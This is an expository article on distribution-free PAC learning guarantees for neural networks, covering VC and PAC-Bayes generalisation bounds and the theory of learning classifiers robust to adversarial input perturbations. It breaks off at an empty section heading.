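# Distribution-free learning guarantees for neural networks and the limits of verifying robustness

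## What a distribution-free guarantee promises

In machine learning, a distribution-free guarantee is a mathematical guarantee that an algorithm will probably learn a rule with a small error, whatever process generates the data. It holds provided that the examples used for learning and the cases the rule is later applied to come from that same process. "Distribution-agnostic" means the same thing. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant gave the guarantee its standard form in 1984, and Servedio (2025) surveys the theory that grew out of it in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

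A neural network with a very low error rate can still fail when its input changes in a way that a person would hardly notice. Theorists therefore look for guarantees that also cover the changed inputs, and for ways to verify that a particular network withstands such changes.

### Learning from a sample

A classifier is a function h that assigns a label to each input. Two labels, 0 and 1, are enough for most of the theory. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the example of medical images, where the label is 1 if the image shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. The classifier receives each image as a list of n numbers, the values of its pixels.

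A feed-forward neural network computes such a function in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The last layer's output determines the label. Training adjusts the weights and constants but leaves the architecture (how many layers and units there are, and how they connect) unchanged. The class H contains every function that one architecture can compute with some choice of weights and constants.

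The data come from an unknown probability distribution D over pairs (x, y), an input and its correct label. The learner, which is the training algorithm, receives a sample S of m pairs, each an independent draw from D. The risk of a classifier is its probability of error on a new draw:

R(h) = P[h(x) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

Nobody can compute the risk, because nobody knows D. The computable substitute is the empirical risk, which is the share of the m sample pairs that h labels wrongly. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing a member of H with the lowest empirical risk. Ordinary network training attempts ERM by changing the weights step by step to reduce the error on the sample, but it isn't certain to reach the minimum. Theorems about ERM usually assume that the learner reaches it.

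### The PAC guarantee

A network that fits its sample perfectly may have learned nothing that carries over to new data. The probably approximately correct (PAC) guarantee rules this out, up to two tolerances. Its original version belongs to the realizable setting, in which some classifier in H has zero risk:

The same learner A and sample-size function m(ε, δ) work for every distribution D for which some member of H has zero risk. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1, if A is trained on a sample S of m(ε, δ) examples from D, then R(A(S)) ≤ ε with probability at least 1 − δ.

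Servedio explains why both tolerances are necessary. The learner must be allowed an error ε because some cases are so rare that it would have to go through practically every possible input to rule out a mistake on them. It must also be allowed a failure probability δ because an unlucky draw may produce a sample that looks nothing like D.

In a distribution-free guarantee, the algorithm and the number of examples are chosen without any knowledge of the distribution D, and the guarantee must then hold even for the worst D. If D came first, the guarantee would be much weaker. It would promise only that for each distribution, some number of examples is enough. That number might be a thousand for one hospital's images and a billion for another's, and since nobody knows D, nobody could tell when to stop collecting.

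It may seem surprising that one sample size can serve every distribution. A short calculation for a class with finitely many members shows why it can. Take a classifier in H whose risk exceeds ε. It labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any such bad classifier gets through the whole sample without an error is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm), where |H| is the number of classifiers in the class. This falls to δ or less once

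m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, 2023) states the result under its usual name, Occam's razor. With a million classifiers, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the bound requires 369 examples. It holds for any D, provided that the examples are drawn independently and that the same D governs both the sample and the risk. For infinite classes, the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, plays the role of ln |H|. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that a finite VC dimension is the essential condition for distribution-free learning.

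A distribution-free guarantee must cover the worst distribution D at each sample size m, and the worst D for a thousand examples need not be the worst for a million. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020), crediting Bousquet and colleagues, reports that the guaranteed error therefore traces an envelope over many learning curves, which may fall at a different rate from the curve of any actual data source.

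The zero-risk assumption is often unrealistic. Two patients whose scans look alike may have different diagnoses, and then no function of the scan is always right. The agnostic setting drops the assumption and changes the target. With the same quantifiers, now over all distributions D, the learner must achieve

R(A(S)) ≤ inf R(h) + ε, where the infimum runs over all h in H.

*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) traces this model to Haussler and to Kearns, Schapire and Sellie. *PAC Learning is just Bipartite Matching (Sort of)* (2025) says that it "shifts the goalposts as necessary". If the best network of an architecture errs on 30% of cases, a learner whose network errs on 31% has met the agnostic target for ε = 0.01. The guarantee is relative to the best network in the class H, so its value depends on how accurate that network is.

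Valle-Pérez and Louis use "agnostic" and "distribution-free" for the same kind of bound, but the terms mean different things. "Distribution-free" describes which distributions the guarantee covers, while "agnostic" describes whether H must contain a perfect classifier. A realizable guarantee, which assumes that H contains one, is also distribution-free over all the distributions that satisfy this assumption.

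### What "every distribution" leaves out

The guarantee holds for each distribution D separately, so it does not cover a change from one D to another. Gourdeau's definition requires the training and test data to be independent draws from the same distribution. Servedio compares a learner facing such a change to an animal that has learned which plants are good to eat in the savannah and then finds itself in a rain forest. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the images may follow a new distribution, in which case the old guarantee no longer applies, however large the original sample was.

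The guarantee also doesn't cover any single input, because risk is an average over D. A network with a risk of 0.01 will mislabel about 100 of the next 10,000 scans, and nobody can tell from the guarantee which ones. If an input has almost no probability under D, the network can mislabel it every time with almost no effect on its risk.

### Small changes to the input

That last gap turned out to matter in practice. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took images that the image-recognition network AlexNet classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label of their choosing. After a barely visible change to an image of a school bus, AlexNet classified it as an ostrich. Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

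In their tests on handwritten digits, one network with two hidden layers of 200 units each made no errors on its training digits and misclassified 1.54% of the test digits. Deliberate changes averaging 0.065 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it misclassify every training digit. Random noise about fifteen times as strong left many digits hardly readable, yet the network still classified 51% of the noisy digits correctly.

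None of this contradicts the PAC guarantee, because the altered images have very little probability under D, so errors on them add almost nothing to the risk. Szegedy and colleagues describe the images as lying in low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image rarely hits. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) liken these classifiers to a Potemkin village, a façade that holds up only for naturally occurring data.

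A guarantee against such changes must first specify which changes count. The perturbation set U(x) contains the versions of x that an adversary may choose. For images the standard choice is a small ball,

U(x) = {z : every pixel of z differs from the same pixel of x by at most ρ}.

The radius ρ can be tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, another image network, with ρ = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step in an ordinary 8-bit image file. The right set of allowed changes depends on the task. Rotating a picture of a cat doesn't change the correct label, as Gourdeau notes, but rotating a six may turn it into a nine.

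The robust risk is the probability that a random input has at least one allowed version that the classifier gets wrong:

R_U(h) = P[there is a z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y], with (x, y) drawn from D.

A single z in U(x) with h(z) ≠ y counts as an error on x, however rare such points are within U(x). The robust risk equals the ordinary risk when U(x) contains only x, and is at least as large when U(x) also contains other points. The formula compares h(z) with y, the label of the original input, but another definition compares h(z) with the true label of z.

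*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) defines robust PAC learning by replacing R with R_U in both settings. The learner receives U in advance, while D remains unknown and arbitrary. The sample is clean because the adversary acts only after training. Tampering with the training data is a separate problem, known as poisoning. The robust counterpart of ERM, robust empirical risk minimisation (RERM), picks the member of H that allowed changes can cause to err on the fewest sample inputs. Hanneke and Shaeiri treat RERM as the formal version of adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs perturbed to make it fail.

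### Three meanings of "verified robust"

Someone who calls a network "verified robust" may be making any of these claims:

1. The pointwise claim: the output is constant around this input, so that h(z) = h(x) for every z in U(x).
2. The sample claim: the output is constant in the same sense around every input in this sample, for example a test set of 1,000 images.
3. The population claim: the robust risk R_U(h) is below a stated number, for example 0.05.

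A certificate is a proof of the pointwise claim for a given network and input. It proves that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. For example, a network that labels every scan "healthy" satisfies the pointwise claim at every input, and therefore the sample claim for any sample, but its robust risk equals the share of scans that are abnormal. Of the three claims, only the population claim refers to the true labels.

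The sample claim does not imply the population claim, even for a network that labels the whole sample correctly. The network's output may be constant around each of 1,000 test images but unstable around the next one. Extending the claim from the sample to future inputs requires a statistical argument, as it does for ordinary error, and some evidence suggests that this step is harder for robustness. Montasser and colleagues cite experiments by Schmidt and colleagues in which the robust risk was far higher than its value on the sample, although the ordinary risk was close to its sample value.

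The population claim does not establish whether the network is robust at a particular input. With a robust risk of 0.05, an allowed perturbation can make the network fail, on average, for one input in twenty, and a given patient's scan may be one of those inputs.

### Existing, finding and checking

Results about robust networks also come in different kinds, which are easy to confuse. Some prove that a good network exists, some prove that an algorithm finds one, and some give a method for checking whether a given network is good.

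It is often easiest to establish that a suitable network exists. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the universal approximation theorem, under which a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate essentially any function, including functions that resist small perturbations. They point out that the theorem does not establish whether training will find such a network.

Finding a good classifier takes examples and computing time. A sample may contain enough information to identify one even when every known method of doing so takes impossibly long, so Gourdeau defines statistical and computational efficiency separately. Montasser and colleagues showed that adding examples is not always enough. They constructed a class H and a perturbation set for which every learner that must output a member of H fails on some distribution, at any sample size, even though H contains a classifier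 with zero robust risk on that distribution.

Ordinary risk is simple to check by counting errors on fresh labelled examples. Robust risk is harder to check because the answer for each example depends on every point in U(x). The digit images of Szegedy and colleagues have 784 pixels. If each pixel may stay as it is or move one step up or down, a single image has up to 3^784 versions, about 10^374, which is too many to try. An attack, which searches for a harmful z, proves instability if it succeeds, but if it fails, a better search might still succeed. Hanneke and Shaeiri list a series of defences that looked sound until someone tried a stronger attack.

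A PAC guarantee, robust or not, applies to the learner before the sample is drawn and limits how often it fails to find a network that meets the target. With δ = 0.01, training on a fresh sample may fail up to 1% of the time, and the guarantee offers no way to recognise a failed run afterwards. A certificate applies to one trained network at one input, whatever data the network learned from, and it gives no assurance that training again would produce an equally stable network.

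## Error bounds for neural networks that hold for every distribution

The sample sizes given so far apply to finite classes. A neural network's weights can take infinitely many values, so its class needs a different argument, which starts from a single classifier.

### From one classifier to the whole class

Suppose someone fixes a classifier h before seeing any data and then counts its errors on m independent examples. Write R̂(h) for the resulting empirical risk. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its expected value, gives

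P[|R̂(h) − R(h)| > ε] ≤ 2e^(−2mε²).

The bound holds for every distribution because D does not appear on the right-hand side. With m = 50,000, the two risks differ by at most 0.0073 with probability at least 99%.

A trained network does not qualify, because training chose it for its low error on the same sample. In a large class some members have a low empirical risk by luck, and ERM seeks them out. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, set out the standard remedy, uniform convergence, which requires the empirical risk to be close to the true risk for every member of H at once. If the two differ by at most ε/2 throughout H, then the ERM classifier h_S satisfies, for every h in H,

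R(h_S) ≤ R̂(h_S) + ε/2 ≤ R̂(h) + ε/2 ≤ R(h) + ε.

The outer steps use uniform convergence, and the middle step holds because h_S has the lowest empirical risk. The result is the agnostic guarantee.

For a finite class, the chance that some member violates the requirement is at most the sum of the individual chances, so m ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples are enough. Every network class is finite on a computer. If each of W parameters occupies 64 bits, there are at most 2^(64W) networks, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David obtain a sufficient sample size of (128W + 2 ln(2/δ))/ε². For a million parameters and ε = 0.1, that is about 12.8 billion examples. They point out that this figure depends on the number format. Storing the parameters in 32 bits would halve it while barely changing the learning problem.

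### Counting labellings instead of classifiers

Many weight settings give the same labels to a given set of inputs. The growth function Π_H(m) is the largest number of different labellings that functions in H can produce on m points. If they produce all 2^m labellings of a set of m points, H shatters that set. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that H shatters.

A threshold classifier on the real line outputs 1 to the left of some threshold and 0 elsewhere. There are infinitely many such classifiers, but they produce at most m + 1 labellings of m points. They shatter any single point but no pair of points, because no threshold gives 0 to the left point and 1 to the right one. Their VC dimension is therefore d = 1.

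Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed how to replace |H| with this count. Their argument uses a second sample of m examples from the same source. If a classifier's empirical risk is far from its true risk, its error counts on the two samples will probably differ, and this difference depends only on how H labels the 2m points. Up to m = d, the growth function equals 2^m, so its logarithm grows in proportion to m and the bound does not improve. Beyond d, the growth function is at most (em/d)^d, so its logarithm grows much more slowly than m and the bound on the error tends to zero.

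*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best known rates. Up to constant factors, learning takes (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples in the realizable setting and (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting. With m examples, the error therefore shrinks like d/m and √(d/m) respectively, so four times as many examples divide it by four in the realizable setting and by two in the agnostic setting. Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor for the worst distribution.

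ERM reaches the agnostic rate. ERM is a proper learner, meaning that it must output a member of H. In the realizable setting, proper learners need an extra factor of ln(1/ε) for some classes. Hanneke removed that factor in 2016 with an improper learner.

The 1/ε² dependence remains even when each input has a definite correct label, unless some network in H computes those labels. Ben-David and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Ben-David and Urner that rules out the faster rate without that condition for any class whose members can disagree on arbitrarily many inputs. Networks with real-valued inputs form such a class.

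### Why the class must be restricted

All these bounds need a restricted class because of the no-free-lunch theorem. For any learning algorithm and any sample size smaller than half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some function has zero risk but the algorithm's classifier has a risk of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. *No-free-lunch theorem for machine learning* (Hirata, 2025) formalises the theorem, following the textbook of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David.

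The proof uses 2m equally likely inputs. The sample reveals the labels of at most m of them. For any unseen input, the 2^(2m) possible labellings form pairs that differ only on that input. The learner receives the same sample under both labellings of a pair, so it predicts the same label for that input, which is wrong under exactly one of them. Averaged over all labellings, the learner therefore errs on half of the unseen inputs. At least half of all the inputs are unseen, so the expected risk averages at least 1/4 over the labellings, and at least one labelling has an expected risk of 1/4 or more.

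The same proof works for any class H that shatters a set of 2m points, because every labelling of those points is then produced by some member of H. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David conclude that m examples are not enough to learn such a class, and that a class with infinite VC dimension is not learnable at any sample size.

Restricting the class can raise the lowest achievable risk. The risk of an ERM classifier is the sum of the approximation error, which is the lowest risk in H, and the estimation error, which comes from using a finite sample to choose the classifier. A larger network can lower the approximation error, but the bound on the estimation error rises with d.

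### The bound for a network of realistic size

The most common unit in current networks is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative values with zero. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) proves that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC dimension of at most a constant times WL log W. It also constructs networks whose VC dimension is at least a constant times WL log(W/L). The two bounds differ by at most a constant factor unless L is almost as large as W.

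The VC dimension d can exceed the number of parameters because one real number can store a whole row of labels in its binary digits. In the construction, the first layer selects the row, and later layers remove digits until they reach the right one. With 1,000 rows of 1,000 labels, the formula of Bartlett and colleagues gives a network with about 33,000 parameters and 5,000 layers that shatters a million points. Some of its weights need 1,000 binary digits, far more than ordinary number formats hold. The VC dimension depends on such weight settings too, because it covers everything the architecture can compute, whether or not training could find it.

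A network with W = 1,000,000 parameters and L = 10 layers might be trained on m = 50,000 examples, the size of the training set of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, WL log W is about 199 million. Dividing by m gives almost 4,000, and the square root is about 63, or 53 with natural logarithms. Since risk cannot exceed 1, the bound is vacuous, meaning that it rules out nothing. Even if d were only W, the square-root term would be about 4.5, and reducing it to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

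A better proof would not make the guarantee useful for these networks. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a two-layer ReLU network that has 2m + n parameters and can fit any labels on any m inputs of n numbers each. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a million parameters are enough to shatter about 498,000 images. A sample of 50,000 is well under half of that, so by the argument above, every learner given such a sample fails on some distribution that a network of this kind labels perfectly. The bound is vacuous for such architectures because it must cover the worst distribution, and real photographs are evidently much easier to learn.

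### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues are better known for an experiment that clearly showed this gap. They replaced the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones and trained standard networks with unchanged settings. A version of the Inception network with 1,649,402 parameters fitted every random label. Its accuracy on test images was 9.78%, about the same as guessing among ten categories. The same architecture trained on the true labels also fitted the whole training sample, but reached 85.75% on test images. Neither run used explicit regularisation (techniques that discourage overfitting, such as penalties on large weights). On ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 categories, a network fitted 95.20% of over a million random labels.

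The gap between the risk and the empirical risk was thus about 0.90 in one case and 0.14 in the other, with the same architecture, sample size and training procedure. A bound computed only from these three factors must hold in both cases, so it cannot be below about 0.90 for either. The same problem affects Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the best member of a class can match random labels on a given sample. Zhang and colleagues concluded that this complexity must be close to its maximum for these networks.

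*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the result rules out the idea that training effectively used only a simple subclass of networks. If it had, random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not. Explicit regularisation does not explain why the networks generalised either, since they did so reasonably well without it. The experiment did not disprove the VC bound, but it showed that the bound could not explain why these networks work.

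### The case against uniform convergence

Many researchers responded by bounding the risk in terms of quantities that training affects, such as the size of the weights or their distance from their starting values. In effect, these bounds apply uniform convergence to a smaller class of networks. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued that uniform convergence can fail no matter how small the class is.

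The first experiments trained networks of depth 5 and width 1,024 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, using one example per update. As the sample size m grew, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but two prominent bounds based on weight norms rose at least as fast as m^0.68. More data made these guarantees worse because the weight norms in the numerator grew faster than the √m in the denominator. The bounds behaved better when each update used more examples.

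Their theorem concerns a linear classifier. Each input has a short part that determines the label and a long part that is Gaussian noise, with far more noise coordinates than training examples. One step of gradient training produces a weight vector that contains the true signal plus the sum of every training example's noise multiplied by that example's label, +1 or −1. On a fresh input, the signal moves the output by 4 in the right direction and the stored noise moves it very little, so the classifier is nearly always right.

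Reversing the sign of the noise in every training example makes the classifier get every example wrong, because the stored noise then contributes about 32 in the wrong direction and overwhelms the signal. The reversed data set is as probable as the original because Gaussian noise is symmetric. Uniform convergence requires every classifier in the class to have similar risk and empirical risk on all but a small fraction δ of possible samples. The excluded samples must be the same for every classifier, and a fraction δ is too small to cover each classifier's own bad data set. The bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, although the true gap is at most ε. This holds even for a class containing only the classifiers that training would produce on this distribution, all of which have tiny test errors.

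A second, experimental example uses a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two categories lie on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. The test error falls as the training set grows from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point to the nearest point on the other sphere and switched its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point.

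These are counterexamples in particular settings. Nagarajan and Kolter only conjecture that large networks in general combine a simple overall boundary with fine irregularities near their training points. Their result covers two-sided uniform convergence, which limits deviations in both directions, and they show that standard PAC-Bayes bounds also become nearly vacuous in their examples. The result does not rule out success with explicit regularisation. It also does not contradict the theory above, because, as *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) notes, uniform convergence can be necessary for learnability in general and still fail to explain one algorithm on one distribution.

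### Can any measure be tight everywhere?

Other complexity measures have had mixed success in practice. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained over 10,000 convolutional networks and tested more than 40 measures on them. Some were promising and others failed surprisingly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) compared 24 measures across many experimental conditions. Each measure had at least one condition in which it always predicted the wrong direction of change.

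Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* that part of this failure is unavoidable. They considered estimates of the risk computed from the sample, the learned classifier and the class H. If m is at most d/2, no such estimate is accurate for every learning algorithm and every realizable distribution. For at least one algorithm and distribution, the estimate is off by about 1/8 or more with substantial probability.

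The same sample and classifier can arise in two ways. Suppose H shatters d equally likely inputs. One algorithm favours the true labelling and has zero risk. Another fits the m sample points and labels the remaining inputs arbitrarily, so it errs on about half of the unseen inputs and has a risk of about (d − m)/2d or more. An estimate based only on the sample and the final classifier must give the same value in both cases. The best choice is the midpoint, which leaves an error of (d − m)/4d, or 1/8 at m = d/2. This failure affects roughly half of the combinations of algorithm and distribution in the construction.

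Knowing the training algorithm helps only up to a point. A second theorem shows that if an algorithm learns certain rich subclasses well from too few examples to learn the whole class, no estimate of its risk can be accurate for all distributions. In a case with 11 labels, based on linear functions in modular arithmetic, the estimate is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4 on some distribution. Gastpar and colleagues point out that some networks can represent and learn parities, which are related functions with two labels.

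The theorems do not imply that a particular bound is loose for a particular network and data source. They also do not cover estimates from a held-out sample, which measure the risk without explaining it. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that researchers disagree about which published bounds fall under their definitions, and they advise stating explicitly for which distributions or algorithms a bound should be tight. A bound can hold for every distribution and still be informative only for some, and PAC-Bayes and compression bounds make use of this.

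### PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

The calculation for finite classes treated all classifiers alike. Suppose instead that someone assigns each classifier h a weight P(h) before seeing the sample, with the weights adding up to at most 1. This assignment is the prior. Allow h to violate its bound with probability δP(h) rather than an equal share of δ. A one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h satisfies

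R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

The bound is tighter for classifiers with more weight under the prior. In a compression bound, the prior comes from a code fixed in advance. A network with a K-bit description has weight 2^(−K), so ln(1/P(h)) = K ln 2. The number of parameters does not matter if the trained network has a short description.

For m = 50,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is below 1 when K is under about 144,000 bits, or one bit for every seven weights of the million-parameter network. At 10,000 bits it is 0.26. The bound can separate the two cases of Zhang and colleagues because a network trained on true labels may compress much further than one that fits random labels. A list of 50,000 random labels from ten categories contains about 166,000 bits, and a network that reproduces the whole list can hardly have a shorter description, so its bound is above 1 and therefore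 vacuous.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from one network to a probability distribution Q over networks, the posterior. A typical posterior adds random noise to the trained weights and draws a new network for each prediction. With R(Q) and R̂(Q) as the average risk and average empirical risk under Q, a standard form of the bound is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m).

KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the posterior Q differs from the prior P. If the network still works with considerable noise in its weights, the posterior can be broad and the divergence small. The prior must not depend on the sample used in the formula, but the posterior may depend on it in any way. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) stresses that the theory therefore doesn't constrain how training selects a network.

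Both formulas hold for every distribution, and only the size of the bound varies with the data. The same is true of the VC bound and the weight-norm bounds. A data-dependent prior can keep this property if it depends on only one part of the sample and the formula uses only the rest.

A better prior can make the bound much tighter. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) considers choosing a prompt, or instruction, for a language model using a few examples. If a prompt has 100 words from a vocabulary of 100,000 and the prior gives every prompt equal weight, the square-root term for 100 examples is about 2.4. A prior informed by data can instead put more weight on the prompts likely to suit the task.

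### How small the bounds have become

Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for neural networks in 2017 by searching for the posterior that minimised a PAC-Bayes bound. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) traces the work that followed, including a 2022 bound of 40.9% on the ImageNet error of MobileViT, an image network. Random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 categories would be wrong 99.9% of the time, so the bound is informative, though far from tight. The paper notes that most of these bounds cover a noisy, compressed or quantised version of the network (quantised weights are rounded to a few bits), and it proposes bounds for the trained network itself.

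Claims to be first in this field need some care. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, present tighter formulas and a way to optimise the bound during training. They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones for neural networks, but the survey, which appeared some months before, already lists non-vacuous results on CIFAR-10.

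The smallest recent error bound for a large image network comes from a preprint, *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026). For a network with 4.2 million parameters trained on the 60,000 MNIST digits, it reports a bound of 8.78%, against 946.8% for a classical PAC-Bayes bound on the weights. The new bound is still more than ten times the test error of 0.82%, and MNIST is an easy task. Because the method works with distributions over data rather than over weights, the argument above for a prior over classifiers does not by itself show that this bound is distribution-free.

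Bounds for language models usually measure the average loss per token (a word or part of a word) rather than the share of wrong labels. Tokens in a text depend on one another, so the formula for independent examples does not apply directly, and researchers use analogous bounds. The 2025 survey lists non-vacuous results for models as large as LLaMA2, but these results rely on quantisation and other modifications.

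*Requential Coding* (2026) obtains shorter descriptions by training a student model on text that models generate. With the data fixed at 2 billion tokens, its bounds and the true test loss both improve as the models grow. Bounds based on rounding the weights of an ordinarily trained model were competitive only for small models trained on unusually large amounts of data. The preprint reports that its method beats even an idealised version of the earlier approach, which rounded weights to 4 bits. However, the new bound applies to the student, not to a model trained in the ordinary way.

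When a developer trains an existing language model further, the starting model can be part of the prior, so only the change in the weights has to be described. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* uses this approach for models trained on tasks with automatically checkable answers. The approach requires the starting model to be independent of the new sample, which it is not if its original training data included the same problems.

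Almost all of these results bound the ordinary risk, or clean error, on unaltered inputs. The 2025 survey mentions one exception, a non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound from 2024 on the adversarial loss of an image network on CIFAR-10. A small bound on the clean error does not imply a small robust risk, as the digit experiments of Szegedy and colleagues showed. Bounding the robust risk requires a new derivation using the robust loss, whose VC dimension can be much larger than d.

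## Learning robust classifiers without assumptions about the data

One way to bound the robust risk is to repeat the argument for ordinary risk with a different loss. The robust loss of a classifier h in H equals 1 on an example (x, y) if h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x), and 0 otherwise. The robust losses of all classifiers in H form the robust loss class, whose VC dimension is denoted d_U. If d_U is finite, uniform convergence holds for the robust risk, and RERM learns H robustly from a sample of size proportional to d_U.

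The class of ordinary losses has the same VC dimension d as H. The robust loss on x, however, depends on the outputs of h throughout U(x). Montasser and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of the robust loss class, d_U, can therefore exceed d by any amount.

### Two inputs and four classifiers

Their construction is small enough to write out for two inputs. Take x₁ and x₂, both with correct label 1, and far enough apart that U(x₁) and U(x₂) do not overlap. Choose two further points a and b in U(x₁), and two further points p and q in U(x₂). The class H contains four classifiers, which output 1 everywhere except at the points in this table:

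| Classifier | Outputs 0 at | Robust error on x₁ | Robust error on x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₀₀ | no point | no | no |
| h₁₀ | a | yes | no |
| h₀₁ | p | no | yes |
| h₁₁ | b and q | yes | yes |

The last two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so the robust loss class shatters the two examples and d_U is at least 2. But H has VC dimension 1, because it shatters no pair of points. To shatter a pair, H would need a classifier that outputs 0 at both points, and b and q are the only pair for which it has one. H doesn't shatter b and q either, because none of its classifiers outputs 0 at just one of them.

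For N inputs, the same construction gives 2^N classifiers, one for each set of inputs where robustness fails, and no two classifiers share a failure point. The VC dimension of H is still 1, while d_U is at least N. Every classifier labels the original inputs correctly, so ordinary risk does not distinguish between them.

### How every proper learner can fail

A large d_U does not by itself prove that learning fails, so Montasser and colleagues proved failure with a variant of the construction. For a sample size m, the variant starts with 3m inputs that all have label 1 and keeps only the classifiers that have a robust error on exactly m of them. The distribution D is uniform over a subset of 2m inputs. One classifier in H has robust errors only on the m inputs outside this subset, so its robust risk is zero.

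The learner sees at most m different inputs, all with label 1. Because it must output a member of H, it must pick a classifier that fails on m inputs. It can avoid failing on the inputs in its sample, but at least half of the others also belong to D, and the sample doesn't show which ones. Averaged over the possible choices of D, at least m/2 of the failures fall on the 2m inputs in D, so the expected robust risk is at least 1/4. Therefore, for some D, the learner's robust risk exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

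The no-free-lunch theorem has the same two constants, but it requires a class that shatters 2m points. The class here has VC dimension d = 1, so ERM learns it from a few examples if only the ordinary risk matters.

This lemma uses a different class for each m. Montasser and colleagues then merged the classes so that each classifier fails on all the inputs that belong to other sample sizes. The merged class still has VC dimension 1, but no proper learner can robustly learn it at any sample size, even in the realizable setting. RERM is a proper learner, as is any training method that minimises a smooth substitute for the robust loss over the networks of one architecture.

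The rule "always output 1" has zero robust risk on all the distributions in the proof. The variant class does not contain this rule, so only an improper learner can choose it.

### Cases in which RERM succeeds

The construction requires large perturbation sets, since with N inputs each set U(x) must contain 2^(N−1) private failure points. If no perturbation set has more than k members, a sample of m examples has at most mk perturbed versions, and by the growth-function bound H can label them in at most (emk/d)^d ways. This limits d_U to about d log k. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, credits the resulting guarantee for RERM to Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour. The construction of Montasser and colleagues shows that proper learners sometimes cannot avoid a factor of log k.

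A digital image has finitely many possible versions, so RERM has a distribution-free guarantee for such images, though it may require many more examples than ordinary learning. For the 784-pixel digits and one-step changes discussed earlier, k is 3^784, whose base-2 logarithm is 1,243. The bound therefore requires roughly a thousand times as many examples, and this factor grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

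For some classes, the geometry keeps d_U small even when the perturbation sets are infinite. The standard example is linear classifiers with perturbations in a ball, for which d_U is at most a constant times d. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved this bound, and *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) uses it. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a more general condition. A classifier's margin set consists of the inputs at which an allowed change flips its output. If both H and the class of its margin sets have finite VC dimension, a proper learner succeeds for every distribution.

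It is less clear what holds for neural networks. In 2019 Montasser and colleagues left open whether any interesting class of networks requires an improper learner. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2018) studied networks whose weight matrices have bounded norms. For the ordinary loss, an upper bound on the Rademacher complexity grows only logarithmically with the input dimension n. For the adversarial loss, the complexity has a lower bound that grows like √n. Uniform convergence therefore requires more training examples when inputs are high-dimensional, but this does not rule it out.

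A milder loss does not necessarily help either. *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* (2022) considers losses between the average perturbation and the worst one, and finds that for some natural choices the gap between the two VC dimensions can still be arbitrarily large.

### Why a majority vote escapes

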